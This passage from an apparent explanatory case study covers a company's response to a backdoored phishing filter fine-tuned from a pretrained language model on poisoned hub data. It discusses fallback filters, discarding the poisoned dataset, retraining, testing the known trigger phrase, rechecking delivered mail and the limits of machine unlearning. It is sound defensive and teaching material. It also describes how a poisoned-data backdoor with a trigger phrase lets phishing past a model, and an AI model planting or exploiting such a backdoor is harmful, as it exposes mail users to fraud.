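Switching to the February filter stops nearly all of the campaign but lets through more than twice as much ordinary phishing. Running both filters avoids that increase but produces up to three times as many false alarms, which may be acceptable for the few days until a new filter is ready. The February filter must be able to block a message on its own, because if the two filters' scores were averaged, a very low phishing score from the backdoored filter could cancel out a high one from the February filter.

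#### Removing the poison and retraining

Deleting only the 250 notices would be risky. If the search that found them catches 80% of poisoned messages, it probably missed about 62 others, and 50 might be enough for a backdoor. Unless the company can vouch for the rest of the hub dataset, it should remove all 40,000 messages, though it could keep those whose text and label match an older copy of the original email collections from a different publisher. The company should keep a copy of the poisoned file in quarantine for its own testing and for other users of the dataset who may want to examine it.

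The new training run should start from the pretrained language model. Starting from the May filter would save little time and could carry the backdoor over, because fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors.

Now that the company knows the phrase, it can add it to 200 phishing messages and run them through both the new filter and the February one. If the February filter passes 10 of them and the new filter passes 12, the backdoor is probably gone. If the new filter passes 100, some of the poison is still in the training file, or the pretrained model has a problem of its own. The company should also run its trusted test set, because a filter trained on far fewer messages may be worse at catching ordinary phishing.

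#### Rechecking past mail

The backdoored filters were in use for 47 days, from 15 April to 1 June. If the campaign ran throughout, about 22,300 of its messages reached inboxes. The company should first search delivered mail for the trigger phrase, which is quick and should find most of them. It can then run the new filter over everything the old ones let through, in case the attacker had a second trigger. Following up those results takes more work, because a false-positive rate of 0.1% among 47 million messages would produce up to 46,500 false alarms. The company might therefore start with mail to the people who can approve payments or change bank details.

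For each phishing message it finds, the company needs to know whether the recipient clicked a link, entered a password or sent money. It may need to reset passwords and call the payroll provider. If the company deletes mail after 30 days, it can no longer check the first 17 days of the period. Finding no phishing messages would not prove that the alarm was false, because the attacker may have planted the backdoor but not used it yet.

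The company should also tell the hub and the dataset's publisher about the poison. If someone stole an honest publisher's write token, the warning lets the publisher revoke it. People who copied the dataset may not hear about the warning.

### Whether unlearning can replace retraining

Machine unlearning tries to change a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain training examples. One simple method reverses the usual training step. Training moves the parameters θ in the direction that lowers the loss, while this method moves them in the direction that raises it for the examples to forget:

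θ_new = θ + η × Σ ∇L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum covers only the poisoned messages, and η is again the learning rate. Too few steps leave part of the backdoor in place, while too many may make the filter worse at recognising genuine payroll notices, because it uses the same parameters for both.

The evidence does not support relying on unlearning to recover from poisoning. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues concluded from earlier reviews that unlearning methods had limited reliability because they often failed to remove the information completely or harmed other parts of the model. That conclusion concerns large generative models, where the aim is usually to remove private or copyrighted text, so it is only indirect evidence about backdoors in a small classifier. NCSC-NZ says that pruning (deleting some of a model's parameters), compression and fine-tuning can reduce some poisoning attacks but often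 worsen performance, and it gives no success rates.

Unlearning also requires the company to know which messages to forget. If it unlearned the 250 notices but missed another 62, the filter might keep the backdoor. Retraining without any of the hub dataset excludes both groups. Unlearning 80% of the training data would have little advantage over retraining from scratch.

Unlearning is attractive mainly because it avoids the cost of retraining, which matters far more to the developer of a large language model than to a company that fine-tunes a small one. If the poison turned out to be in the pretrained model, the company could fine-tune a different one.

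With the 100 voting filters, retraining takes less computation when only a little of the data is bad. Removing 20 false staff reports would affect at most 20 of the filters, and the company would retrain only those on their remaining messages. Unlike approximate unlearning, this completely removes the reports' influence on the fine-tuned filters. It would save almost no computation when removing the hub dataset, because those 40,000 messages would be spread across all 100 parts of the training data.
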